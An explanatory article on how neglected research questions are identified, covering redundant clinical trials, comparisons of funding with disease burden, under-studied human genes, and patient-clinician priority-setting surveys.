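Researchers who don't check whether others have already settled a question may spend years on it. Trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery, are a well-documented example. *Redundant trials can be prevented* includes a 2005 analysis of these trials by Fergusson and colleagues in an overview of studies that measured redundancy. The analysis covered 64 randomised trials, published between 1987 and 2002, that compared aprotinin with a placebo or no active treatment and reported how many patients needed a blood transfusion around the time of surgery.

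They then carried out a cumulative meta-analysis, arranging the trials by date and recalculating the combined result each time they added one, to show what anyone could have known at each point. By the 12th trial, published in June 1992, the combined odds ratio had settled at 0.25, meaning that aprotinin cut the odds of a transfusion by three quarters. For example, if 60% of patients would otherwise need a transfusion, about 27% would need one with aprotinin. The upper end of the confidence interval never exceeded 0.65, below the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

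Researchers published another 52 trials over the following ten years, and most of them seem to have known little about the earlier work. The median trial report cited only 20% of earlier trials, and seven of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* adds that the share of earlier reports cited fell from a high of 33% to 10% over the period, and that none of the trial reports cited either of two systematic reviews from the 1990s.

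Some of this repetition may have been useful, since half of the trials had 64 patients or fewer and a large trial can confirm what several small ones suggest. But that would justify one or two large trials after 1992, not 52 more of all sizes. Fergusson and colleagues also included any trial that reported on transfusions, so some teams may have been mainly interested in something else, but this does not explain why so few of them cited the earlier results.

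Other treatments have a similar history. *Redundant trials can be prevented* also describes an analysis by Lau and colleagues of streptokinase, a drug for heart attacks. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced deaths. Researchers then enrolled 34,542 patients in 25 further trials, which had little or no effect on the estimate. Robinson cites a more recent study of statins for heart disease in mainland China, which identified about 2,000 redundant trials and attributed more than 500 deaths to them.

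Coverage figures do not show this kind of waste. They would have been the same for aprotinin after 12 trials as after 64, and a gap map would have shown only a larger bubble.

### Gaps outside the review question

Reviewers can explain why a well-studied question is still open, or show that it is closed, but only if it is the question they posed. Researchers kept comparing aprotinin with a placebo or no active treatment, although surgeons also had two cheaper drugs for reducing blood loss. Carless, Moxey and colleagues (2005) noted in *Are antifibrinolytic drugs equivalent in reducing blood loss and transfusion* that it was still not known whether these drugs worked as well as aprotinin. The 64 trials could not have answered that question because none gave its control group another active drug.

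A large trial called BART later compared all three drugs in high-risk heart surgery. In 2007, the investigators stopped it early, after 6% of the patients on aprotinin had died within 30 days, compared with about 4% of those on the other two drugs. The manufacturer then withdrew aprotinin from sale. Canadian and European regulators later criticised the trial and allowed the drug to return, but the investigators rejected their criticisms. The comparison with other drugs deserved attention much earlier, whoever is right about aprotinin's safety.

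That gap was fairly easy to express, because reviewers only had to replace "no active treatment" with "another drug" in the comparison. An outcome that nobody has thought of is much harder to find. The closest category in the framework is "not the right information", which reviewers can use when trials measured the wrong outcome, but only if they know which outcome they wanted instead.

The research that reviewers recommend also makes such a discovery less likely. Doctors first recognised the fear of falling by observing patients, not by running a trial. Ruzive and colleagues found that 73% of the nutrition reviews called for more randomised trials. Only six of the 150 called for observational studies, and two for qualitative studies, such as interviews. Clarke and colleagues did not count suggestions for research that a Cochrane review could not include, such as studies of how a condition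 develops.

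## Funders' comparisons of research spending with need

Reviewers can show that a question is still open, but they seldom say whether it matters more than other open questions. Funders have to judge this every time they set a budget. Some funders and many outside researchers sort a funder's grants by disease and compare spending on each disease with the harm it causes.

### How funders sort their grants

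Since 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used software to assign its projects to categories such as asthma, chronic pain and neuroscience. NIH experts define each category by a list of weighted terms. In the asthma category, "hay fever" has a higher weight than "allergen", according to NIH guidance. The experts then test the definition on every project in the database and adjust the terms if the wrong projects appear.

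NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) lists 332 categories. Many overlap, and the NIH counts a project's full cost in every category that fits. In the NIH's hypothetical example, a project called "Depression in older men with diabetes" would appear under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the combined total of those categories. Other projects appear in no category, and basic research is especially hard to place.

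The NIH's spending categories are mostly those that Congress and federal agencies have asked about. *What is the background behind the Research, Condition and Disease Classification (RCDC)*, a help page from the research database Dimensions, contrasts them with a systematic classification. The NIH considers requests for new categories each year, but an illness without a category has no spending figure until someone successfully requests one.

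British funders use the Health Research Classification System (HRCS), in which trained staff usually read each award's title and abstract and code it by health category and type of research activity. The Medical Research Council lists 21 health categories, such as cancer and infection, and 48 types of activity, from basic biology to health services. Analysts divide each award's money among its codes, so the categories add up to total spending.

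The British categories are much broader than the American ones. Carter, Sherbon and Viney (2016), in *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data*, acknowledge that the British system cannot separate Alzheimer's research from other neurological research, but defend the broad categories as cheaper and better suited to national strategy. Many grants are also classed as "generic health relevance" because they fit no other category, as Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?* explains. That category accounted for a quarter of spending in the UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), which covered more than 23,500 projects.

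Coding the type of research can expose gaps that a count by disease would miss. In 2004/05 only 2.5% of British research spending went to prevention, and by 2014 the share had risen to 5.4%. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration gives its earlier reports some of the credit for this increase, but the first report, published in 2006, cannot have prompted the largest initiative behind it, which began in October 2004.

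Both systems leave out most research by industry, which accounts for about half of British spending on health research. A disease that looks neglected in the public figures may have drug companies working on it.

### From healthy years lost to a ratio

Most of these comparisons measure need in DALYs, or healthy years lost. The total for a disease has two parts, as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) explains:

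$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + \text{years lived with disability}$$

If the ideal lifespan is 85 years, a death from a disease at 60 adds 25 years of life lost. If another person lives with the disease for ten years, and researchers give it a disability weight of 0.2, where 0 means full health and 1 is equivalent to death, that adds two years lived with disability. The total for the two people is 27 DALYs.

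The simplest measure of neglect divides a disease's share of research by its share of need:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of research}}{\text{share of need}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the shares match, and a ratio below 1 means that the disease gets less research spending than would be proportional to its burden. The table gives this ratio for five of the 29 conditions for which Gillum and colleagues collected NIH spending in 2006 and North American DALYs in 2004. Together the 29 conditions received $11.9 billion and caused 27.4 million DALYs.

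| Condition | NIH funding | Share of funding | DALYs | Share of DALYs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 24.4% | 583,000 | 2.1% | 11.5 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | 6.0% | 684,000 | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| Asthma | $283 million | 2.4% | 755,000 | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Depression | $335 million | 2.8% | 4,564,000 | 16.6% | 0.17 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | 0.6% | 1,647,000 | 6.0% | 0.09 |

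A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a condition is overfunded or underfunded, because the ratio depends on which other conditions are on the list. If AIDS is removed, every other condition's share of the money rises by about a third, and the ratio for asthma rises from 0.86 to 1.12. Asthma would no longer look underfunded, even though its budget and burden had not changed. Depression's ratio would still be far below 1, at 0.22.

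The ratio also depends on which population's illness is counted. Tuberculosis received $150 million and caused only about 10,000 DALYs in North America, so its ratio was about 35, three times that of AIDS. But most of the harm from tuberculosis occurs elsewhere, so a funder concerned with global health might consider the same budget too small.

Gillum and colleagues estimated the $719 million shortfall for depression by comparing its funding with what the NIH usually spent on a condition with that many DALYs. A condition with twice the DALYs typically received only 37% more money. A ratio of 1 is a stricter standard because it requires twice the money for twice the DALYs, and by that standard depression was short by $1.6 billion.

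### What the comparisons have found

In a 1999 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH spending on 29 conditions in 1996 with several measures of disease burden. Funding had no clear relationship with the number of new or existing cases, and a weak one with the number of deaths. DALYs predicted funding best, but they accounted for only 39% of its variation. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding whichever measure the researchers used to predict it.

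Gillum and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 2006 figures and found that DALYs accounted for 33% of the variation in NIH spending. The worldwide burden of disease accounted for 30%. The results also depended on how grants were classified. For 2007, when the NIH had spending figures from both its old and new accounting methods, DALYs accounted for 34% of the variation under the old method and 27% under the new.

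In 1996, research on perinatal conditions received $124 million less than expected by this method, but in 2006 it looked overfunded. Its funding had grown at about the same rate as the whole NIH budget, so the NIH had not made these conditions a priority. Over the same period, the DALYs they caused had fallen by 55%.

*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) followed 27 conditions from 1994 to 2019 and found a much weaker relationship. Without HIV/AIDS, DALYs accounted for an average of 13% of the variation in funding. With HIV/AIDS included, the average across the paper's five measures of burden was below 1%.

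The choice of scale probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which treat every doubling as an equal step and so reduce the influence of one very large budget. Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, so AIDS had a large effect on the result. Logarithms are better for checking whether funding tends to rise with burden, while percentages are better for checking whether funding is proportional to burden.

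Extra money has not necessarily brought funding closer in line with disease burden. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008 and 2019*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) found a correlation between funding and DALYs of 0.30 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2019. In 2009, Congress gave the NIH additional funds outside the normal process, which could have gone to the diseases most underfunded relative to their burden. The correlation for that money was 0.35, almost the same as for the regular budget.

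Congress also raised spending on Alzheimer's disease sharply from 2016, although the disease's share of the burden had not changed. Carter and Gevorkian report that some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. Because the NIH's software classifies projects by their wording, this could make spending on Alzheimer's look larger than it was.

Research can follow need within each country and still neglect the needs of most people worldwide. In *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014) compared the number of medical papers on 111 conditions with the DALYs each condition caused. Conditions with a greater worldwide burden had slightly fewer papers, but clinical trials within countries tended to follow the local burden. Rich countries publish most of the research, so their illnesses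 get most of the attention. In *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, Yegros-Yegros and colleagues (2020) considered geography, industry and the incentives to publish as possible causes of the same mismatch.

The 2025 study by Schmallenbach and colleagues is the largest of these comparisons. It contains 8.6 million links between papers and diseases, drawn from 6.7 million separate papers, since one paper can concern several diseases. To summarise the mismatch across 16 disease groups in a single number, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

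$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

Here *p* is a disease group's share of DALYs and *q* is its share of papers. If the shares match for every group, *D* is zero. If two diseases had equal burdens but one had 80% of the papers and the other had 20%, *D* would be 0.22. The actual figure for 2021 was 0.18.

Cancer and neurological disorders had more research than their burden would suggest, while heart disease and maternal and newborn conditions had less. The overall mismatch narrowed after 1999 as the burden shifted, mainly through a decline in infectious and other communicable diseases. Schmallenbach and colleagues also compared each year's burden with the research published ten years later and found no sign that scientists were responding slowly. The pattern was the same for basic and clinical research, and for papers with and without industry authors. Only industry's late-stage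 drug trials matched burden clearly less well.

### Illnesses that are missing from both counts

An illness's ratio can be calculated only if the illness has its own code. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) explains that the Global Burden of Disease study, which supplies many of the world's DALY estimates, places sickle cell disease, for example, in a group called "other non-communicable diseases". Schmallenbach and colleagues excluded that group because they could not assign it to a specific disease, so neither the harm from sickle cell disease nor the research on it would affect their results.

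The burden study counts Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, among "other neurological disorders", and the British system would count research on it as neurological. If British funders stopped funding research on Huntington's and spent the money on Alzheimer's instead, the figures for neurological research would stay the same.

Undercounting both the research and the need can also make a shortfall look smaller. Suppose an illness causes 2% of all DALYs and gets 0.5% of research, so its ratio is 0.25 and its shortfall is 1.5 percentage points. If doctors record half the cases under other diagnoses and coders misfile half the studies, the illness will appear to have 1% of DALYs and 0.25% of research. The ratio is still 0.25, but the shortfall falls to 0.75 percentage points. If only the cases are undercounted, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the illness looks half as neglected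 as it is.

The rules for counting deaths can have a similar effect. The burden study assigns each death to one cause, and it assigns the death of someone with both HIV and tuberculosis to HIV. Wang points out that such a death then adds nothing to the case for better antibiotics. The NIH's own table instead counts a death under every condition mentioned on the death certificate, so the same death could appear under both diseases.

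Better software can recover some of the missing research. Earlier studies usually linked papers to diseases through the diagnostic codes that hospitals use for records and billing. When Schmallenbach and colleagues tested this method on papers from journals devoted to particular diseases, it found 73% of them. A language model that matched subject headings directly to diseases found 95%. But the model could match papers only to diseases already in the burden study, and it could not recover cases that doctors had failed to diagnose.

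### Whether money should follow burden

Even with perfect counts, a low ratio would not prove that a funder had made a mistake. Research money does more good where scientists can make progress, and they may have nothing promising to try against a terrible disease. Research on one disease can also help people with another. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV research helped scientists develop drugs against hepatitis C, a benefit that the ratio for AIDS leaves out.

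Some philosophers who favour proportional funding accept part of this objection. Wang discusses Philip Kitcher's "fair-share principle", under which research on each disease should match its contribution to total suffering, setting aside how tractable the disease is. Joseph Millum's version applies to the extent that scientific opportunities are equal. On these views, a funder starts from burden and needs a reason to depart from it. That seems right, but it means that establishing neglect requires comparing scientific prospects as well as calculating a ratio.

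There is some evidence that opportunity does not explain most of the mismatch. Gillum and colleagues tested the number of patents and the number of papers in leading journals on each condition as rough indicators of scientific productivity. Neither remained in their final model, but the income of charities devoted to the condition did. DALYs and charity income together accounted for 41% of the variation in funding, which suggests that organised advocacy may matter. But this is a weak test of opportunity, because patents and papers reflect past work rather than what scientists could do next.

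The stability of research is harder to reconcile with the objection. Scientific prospects must have changed a good deal between 1999 and 2019, yet the 16 disease groups kept almost the same shares of the world's papers. Habit and long training seem more likely to explain this than two decades of unchanged opportunity. But the groups are broad, so scientists could have moved from one cancer to another, for example, without changing the shares.

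Opportunity also depends partly on earlier funding. Few laboratories may be ready to study a neglected disease because nobody has paid to train people or build the tools. Researchers can change direction quickly when they have money and an urgent reason. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% in 2019 to at least 12% in the next two years. But few diseases create an emergency on that scale, and some scientists worried that the rush would take expertise away from other illnesses.

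Judgements about which research is promising may favour some subjects. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) studied NIH grant applications from 2011 to 2015 in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists*. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, which won funding less often than research on biological mechanisms. Choice of topic accounted for more than 20% of the gap in awards between black and white applicants, after allowing for their previous achievements and other factors. A funder's record of successful applications is therefore a poor guide to what scientists wanted to study. The finding does not prove that reviewers undervalued research on communities and populations, since the parts of the NIH that fund it may have had less money.

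Wang has other objections to proportional funding. Back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%, so proportional funding would give the two pairs nearly equal budgets. Yet malaria harms a typical patient far more than back pain does. Millum would give extra weight to severe illness, but someone would then have to decide how much. A promising line of research may also be so expensive that the same money would do more good elsewhere.

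Wang's main criticism is that the burden study attributes harm to immediate causes such as lung cancer and heart disease, and not to smoking or poor education. Research on helping people quit smoking could reduce several of these diseases, but the study assigns it no share of the burden. A funder who allocated money by DALYs might therefore pay for a new lung cancer drug and neglect prevention. Wang suggests producing parallel versions of the burden study, at least one of which would cover these more distant causes. Each version would still require choosing which causes to include.

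### When importance has to be judged

Fields outside medicine usually have no equivalent of the DALY. *The relation between research priorities and societal demands* (Ciarli and Ràfols, 2019) instead used national statistics on how people used rice and what farmers and consumers needed. It compared these with each country's main rice research topics, identified from publications between 1983 and 2012. Some topics matched the needs well, but overall the needs explained a country's research only to a limited extent. Important mismatches concerned rice as food and its role in nutrition.

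The rice study could show that research on a topic did not follow the need for it. But without a common unit, its statistics could not show how much research on exports would be worth giving up for research on nutrition. Measures of need are even more limited in other subjects. Biologists looking for neglected genes have a complete list of genes but no agreed measure of importance, and researchers comparing AI risks often have to rely on expert ratings.

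Someone then has to choose the weights. Suppose a funder spends 60% of its falls budget on treating fractures, 30% on exercise and 10% on the fear of falling. A panel of doctors divides 100 points of importance among them as 50, 30 and 20, while a panel of patients chooses 20, 30 and 50. For the fear of falling, the ratio of spending share to importance share is 0.5 by the doctors' weights and 0.2 by the patients'. Both ratios are below 1, so the conclusion that it gets too little is fairly secure. But matching spending to the doctors' weights would double its budget, while matching it to the patients' would multiply it by five.

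The funder needs points for this calculation, but many panels produce only a ranking. A ranking of fractures, exercise and fear would not show whether the first was slightly more important than the third or ten times as important, so the funder could not calculate each subject's share of need. Panel members may also work on the subjects they judge. A fracture surgeon could sincerely rate fractures highly because the surgeon spends the working day treating them.

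DALYs also depend on judgement, since people had to decide how bad it is to live with each condition. But researchers apply one published set of weights to every disease, and anyone who disagrees can change a weight and repeat the calculation. A funder that relies on a panel can allow a similar check by publishing each member's scores instead of only the average. Readers could then see whether a supposed gap depends on two or three members' scores.

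Changes over time are harder to interpret when a panel rates importance. Gillum and colleagues could attribute most of the change in perinatal research's position to a fall in the burden of perinatal conditions. If a panel's score for these conditions had fallen by 55% over the same ten years, the conditions might have become less harmful, or the second panel might have had fewer paediatricians.

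## Studies that count research against a complete catalogue

People chose what to include in the lists behind gap maps, spending categories and burden studies, so a subject that nobody thought of could be missing from both the list and the research. Human genes are an unusual exception, because scientists sequenced the human genome whether or not a given stretch of DNA interested anyone. Their work produced a nearly complete list of about 19,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins.

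Genes are the cleanest available test of neglect because a gene is on the list whether or not any biologist has ever wanted to study it. A draft of the human genome sequence appeared in 2000, after decades of research on individual genes, so researchers can compare attention before and after. If biologists had ignored most genes only because they didn't know about them, their work should have spread to more genes once they had the list.

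### Attention before and after the genome sequence

More than 75% of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% that scientists knew about before they mapped the genome, BioWorld reported. *Too many roads not taken* (Edwards and colleagues, 2011) urged biologists to work on the many proteins discovered since then.

*The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), a longer analysis by Isserlin, Bader, Edwards and colleagues, includes a count of papers on each of the 518 human kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins. Biologists published the full list of kinases in 2002. The 50 kinases most studied by then accounted for 84% of the papers up to 2002, 77% from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009. The 300 least studied received 5% of the papers in 2009.

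Isserlin and colleagues cite evidence that some of the neglected kinases are important, which makes the neglect harder to justify. When biologists suppressed individual kinases in experiments, most of the ones that cells turned out to need had received little study. A few kinases became popular after 2002. The three largest increases were for BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, after geneticists linked the first to cancer and the other two to Parkinson's disease.

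However, a link to disease was often not enough to attract research if biologists lacked the tools to study a protein. Isserlin and colleagues examined this in the nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that respond to hormones and other small molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them at roughly the same time in the 1990s, when all seemed promising for drug development and nobody knew what they did. By 2009, biologists could buy a good chemical probe, a compound that lets them switch a receptor on or off, for each of the 19 most-studied receptors but for only two of the other 29.

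Research on a receptor tended to increase when its probe came out. Chemists might have made probes for the receptors that were already becoming popular, although drug companies had searched for probes across the whole family. Isserlin and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate cause from correlation. Among ion channels (proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes), which had few probes, research followed links to disease more closely.

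Neglected proteins tend to stay neglected because few people will study a protein without a research tool for it, and few will make a tool for a protein that nobody studies. Edwards told The Scientist that the usual justification for projects is "a circular argument", because scientists justify working on a protein by its importance, which is hard to show before anyone has studied it.

Drug developers are also slow to try new proteins. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) found that over 96% of recorded trials focused on previously tested drug targets. The tested drugs acted on only 12% of the human interactome, the network of interacting proteins in the body. At that rate, it would take 170 years to reach every protein that a drug could plausibly target.

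### What predicts how much research a gene gets

The most detailed study of the causes is by Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. They combined data from 36 sources and described each gene by 430 features, such as its length, the electrical charge of its protein and how active it is in different tissues. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers on the other 10%, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

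They measured the model's accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the genes with the actual order:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a gene's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of genes. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a random order gives about 0. Ranking four genes correctly except for swapping the top two gives 0.8.

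| Information in the model | Predicted quantity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 430 features | Papers on the gene | 0.64 |
| The 15 most useful features | Papers on the gene | 0.61 |
| All features, plus the year of the first paper on the gene | Papers on the gene | 0.75 |
| All features, plus the number of papers on related genes in other species | Papers on the gene | 0.87 |
| Features, plus when scientists first reported related genes in other species | NIH funding | 0.70 |
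| Known links to disease only | NIH funding | 0.43 |
| Features, first reports and links to disease | NIH funding | 0.73 |

Scientists had already suspected that each of the 15 most useful features affected how easily they could study a gene with older methods. For example, a gene active in many tissues was easier to detect in the 1980s. The early start had a lasting effect. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 were 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

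The predictions of paper counts do not clearly separate ease of study from importance. Four of the 15 features concern how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene, and a gene that the body can't do without is probably important. The funding results are better evidence that ease of study mattered more. Known links to disease predicted funding much less well than the other information did, and adding them to the model barely improved it. The comparison may even overstate how well disease links predict funding, because scientists are more likely to discover a gene's role in a disease if they are already studying the gene.

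Importance does have some influence on what gets studied. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show strong genetic signs of importance, such as repeated associations with human traits. But the difference in average attention was much larger, at 13-fold. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) similarly found that, over three decades of research on baker's yeast, biologists tended to study important subjects earlier but also preferred familiar subjects to new ones.

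For many neglected genes, difficulty is no longer a good reason to study something else. Stoeger and colleagues reported that 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, yet data that could help biologists plan experiments already existed for 83% of these. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody had followed up on it until shortly before their study. They estimated that biologists would need at least another five decades at the current pace to study every gene sufficiently.

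These figures may understate the neglect. Stoeger and colleagues considered only genes with an official name and at least one research paper. A third of the named genes also lacked data on some of the 430 features, so the full model covered only 12,948 genes. Genes with missing data tended to have fewer papers.

### Where understudied genes drop out

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) investigates why some genes remain neglected even though biologists can now test nearly every gene in a single experiment. It covers 909 studies that used one of four genome-wide methods. For each method, it compares the genes that the experiments picked out, known as hits, with the hits named in the studies' titles and abstracts. It also counts the hits that appeared in the titles and abstracts of later papers citing those studies.

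| Method | Studies | Hits | Hits named by the authors | Hits named in citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling genes to see what changes (CRISPR screens) | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Measuring changes in gene activity (transcriptomics) | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| Finding proteins that bind to each other (affinity purification) | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
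| Comparing the DNA of many people (genome-wide association) | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

The low percentages are weak evidence of neglect. As one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out, an abstract has no room for thousands of genes, and authors may mention a familiar one to show that the experiment worked. The 18,295 hits in the second row also include almost every human gene, so being a hit in at least one of those studies is little evidence of a gene's importance.

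Authors tended to name the better-studied genes. The hits from the gene-activity experiments had received about as much attention as human genes in general, so a random selection of hits would have been about as well studied. But the 161 that authors named were far better studied. The pattern held when Richardson and colleagues took only one named gene from each title and abstract.

Understudied genes therefore drop out mainly between the end of an experiment and the publication of its results. Richardson and colleagues could not tell at which step this happens. Some teams may have tried to follow up an unfamiliar gene and failed, while others may never have considered it. Later researchers mostly repeated the original teams' choices of genes or corrected them slightly.

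Across the biomedical literature, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations since 2001, although scientists might avoid such genes for fear that nobody will cite the work. A scientist would not necessarily gain citations by switching to an obscure gene, because popular genes may attract more weak papers that nobody cites. For genome-wide experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well studied a gene is and how often papers on it are cited, so authors seem to have little to lose by naming an unfamiliar gene.

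Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 possible reasons for the authors' choices and found that 33 were associated with those choices for at least one method. Among the strongest were the number of existing papers on a gene and whether Addgene, which distributes DNA samples to laboratories, had a sample for that gene.

As a remedy, they built an app called Find My Understudied Genes (FMUG). A scientist enters the hits from an experiment and filters them by practical criteria, such as whether a gene has a counterpart in an animal the laboratory can study. The app shows the number of papers on the genes before and after filtering, so the scientist can see whether the filters are removing the little-studied ones.

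The team used an early version of the app to look for neglected genes in ageing and chose one called *Sfpq*, which becomes less active as mice age. Other researchers had shown that cells need it to copy long genes. This suggested that long genes in general become less active with age, and the team confirmed the idea in several species. Two other groups published the same finding within about three months. The app led to a sound idea, but one that researchers would probably have found without it. It is still unknown whether the app changes what most of its users study.

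### Testing whether the neglected genes mattered

Counting papers cannot show whether a neglected gene does anything important. In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) tested whether neglected genes matter in fruit flies. They first built a database, the "Unknome", that scores how much biologists know about each family of related proteins. The score depends on the number and reliability of the entries about those proteins in a shared reference database. Among families containing human proteins, the share scoring two or less fell from 43% to 23% over ten years, but the best-known families continued to receive the most new papers. Mistaken entries in the reference database can hide neglect by making an unknown protein look familiar.

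Rocha and colleagues then selected fly genes that scored one or less and had counterparts in humans and most other animals. They suppressed each gene in turn to see whether the flies survived. At first, 162 of 358 genes seemed essential, but other scientists later found that some of the fly strains had a defect that could itself harm the flies. After the team removed those strains, 260 genes remained, and the flies needed 62 of them (24%) to survive normally.

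The team tested the other 198 genes further. They expected earlier biologists to have found most genes with obvious effects on development, so they chose traits that are harder to measure, such as resistance to starvation and climbing speed. Suppressing any one of 12 genes reduced male fertility, and five of the 12 had human counterparts that other researchers were linking to primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disorder that can cause infertility.

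Some of the results were probably false positives. When the team disabled four of the fertility genes by a more reliable method, only two proved necessary for fertility. When they disabled a fifth gene, which had seemed to affect wing growth, females still laid eggs, but the embryos failed to develop.

The experiment is good evidence that a lack of research on a gene does not mean the gene is unimportant. It is weaker evidence about neglected genes as a whole, because the team chose genes that evolution had preserved across many species, which are especially likely to matter. The team also did not run the same tests on a matching set of well-studied genes, so the 24% is not evidence that neglected genes matter more or less than well-studied ones.

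### How cautious choices slow a whole field

Studying a familiar gene may be sensible for a biologist's career, but many such choices together can slow discovery. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled this using a network of molecules from millions of biomedical papers. They linked two molecules if both appeared in the same paper, and treated research as a series of experiments that gradually uncovered the links.

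Suppose there are ten molecules, which can form 45 pairs. Each molecule appears in nine of those pairs. If ten laboratories each test a pair that includes the most popular molecule, at least two of them must test the same pair, and the 36 pairs without that molecule go untested.

Rzhetsky and colleagues described scientists' research strategies with five parameters, including how strongly scientists preferred central molecules. They tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer. According to Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, the team judged each strategy by how many experiments it took to find a fixed share of the links known today. The choices scientists actually made in papers from 1976 to 2010 were far from the most efficient.

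Cautious choices work well in a new field, where many nearby experiments succeed. As the field matures, the best strategy becomes more adventurous, but scientists have become more cautious. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports two possible remedies. Scientists could publish failed experiments so that others don't repeat them, and funders could support investigators or groups instead of single projects, so that the recipients could balance risky work against safer work.

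The model is a simplification. Ball notes that learning how a known drug works is valuable even if it adds no link to the network. The links are also a less independent reference list than the genome, because they include only relationships that scientists have already reported. The model gives a strategy no credit for leading to a relationship that is still undiscovered, so the results may understate the value of exploring.

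### What a catalogue leaves out

Even a complete list of genes leaves out the questions that could be asked about each one. A biologist can study every gene and still not test for the effect that matters, as would have happened if Rocha and colleagues had measured only survival. A gene with many papers may also seem well covered even if nobody has looked for one of its important roles.

Many questions also concern several genes at once. The 19,000 genes form about 180 million pairs, so unstudied combinations are as hard to interpret here as in a large evidence gap map.

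The choice of what to catalogue also matters. Stoeger and colleagues mention that biologists were surprised to discover microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes without being turned into proteins. Biologists had long paid little attention to that kind of regulation, and a list of protein-coding genes would not include microRNAs.

Few fields have such a catalogue. Stoeger and colleagues suspect that ease of study shapes other sciences as well, and give the example of mathematicians, who for centuries worked almost entirely on smooth curves and only recently turned to infinitely rough ones. This neglect can't be measured in the same way, because nobody has a complete list of curves.

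To build a comparable catalogue, a field would need a procedure that identifies the items without anyone judging which are interesting, as sequencing did for genes. Experts who list the ways an AI system might fail, for example, have no such procedure. The field would also need a way to check how much is missing from the catalogue. Splitting a textbook into topics would meet neither requirement, because the author has already left out whatever seemed unimportant.

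Researchers must also be able to match studies to items. This was difficult even for genes, which have official names. Isserlin and colleagues had to search for every alias of each protein and then exclude abbreviations such as "APE" and "MR" because they brought up unrelated papers. Matching would be much harder for items such as "social causes of illness", where two readers could disagree about which papers belong.

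Finally, the field would need a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how much research an item has received. Geneticists have one in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people without first choosing which genes to examine. C1orf106 stood out in these studies despite the lack of research on it.

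## Surveys that ask which questions are missing

Most fields have no complete list of things to study, as genetics has in the genome, so organisations looking for neglected questions often survey people. Some surveys invite respondents to write their own questions. Others ask them to rate a list the organisers have drawn up, which makes the answers easy to compare but gives respondents little chance to point out missing questions.

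### How the James Lind Alliance collects questions

The James Lind Alliance (2021) describes a widely used open method in its guidebook. The Alliance, a non-profit British initiative founded in 2004, helps partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. More than 130 partnerships have published a top ten, according to the University of Oxford's *Priorities for Health and Care Research*.

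A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians first decides what the partnership will cover. It then surveys many more people from these groups, usually with open questions about what they would like research to answer. An information specialist removes submissions that are out of scope, groups similar ones and rewrites them as questions that researchers could study. The specialist also searches the literature for gaps that other researchers have recorded.

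Partnerships next remove any question that existing research has already answered. A question stays if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review addresses it, or if such a review shows that the answer is still uncertain.

Patients, carers and clinicians then vote, usually online, to cut the list to fewer than 30 questions. The final ranking takes place at a workshop of about 30 people, according to Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*. Participants discuss and rank the questions in small groups, and the facilitators combine the groups' rankings. The participants then form new groups and rank the questions again before everyone agrees on a final ten. The whole process takes 12 to 18 months.

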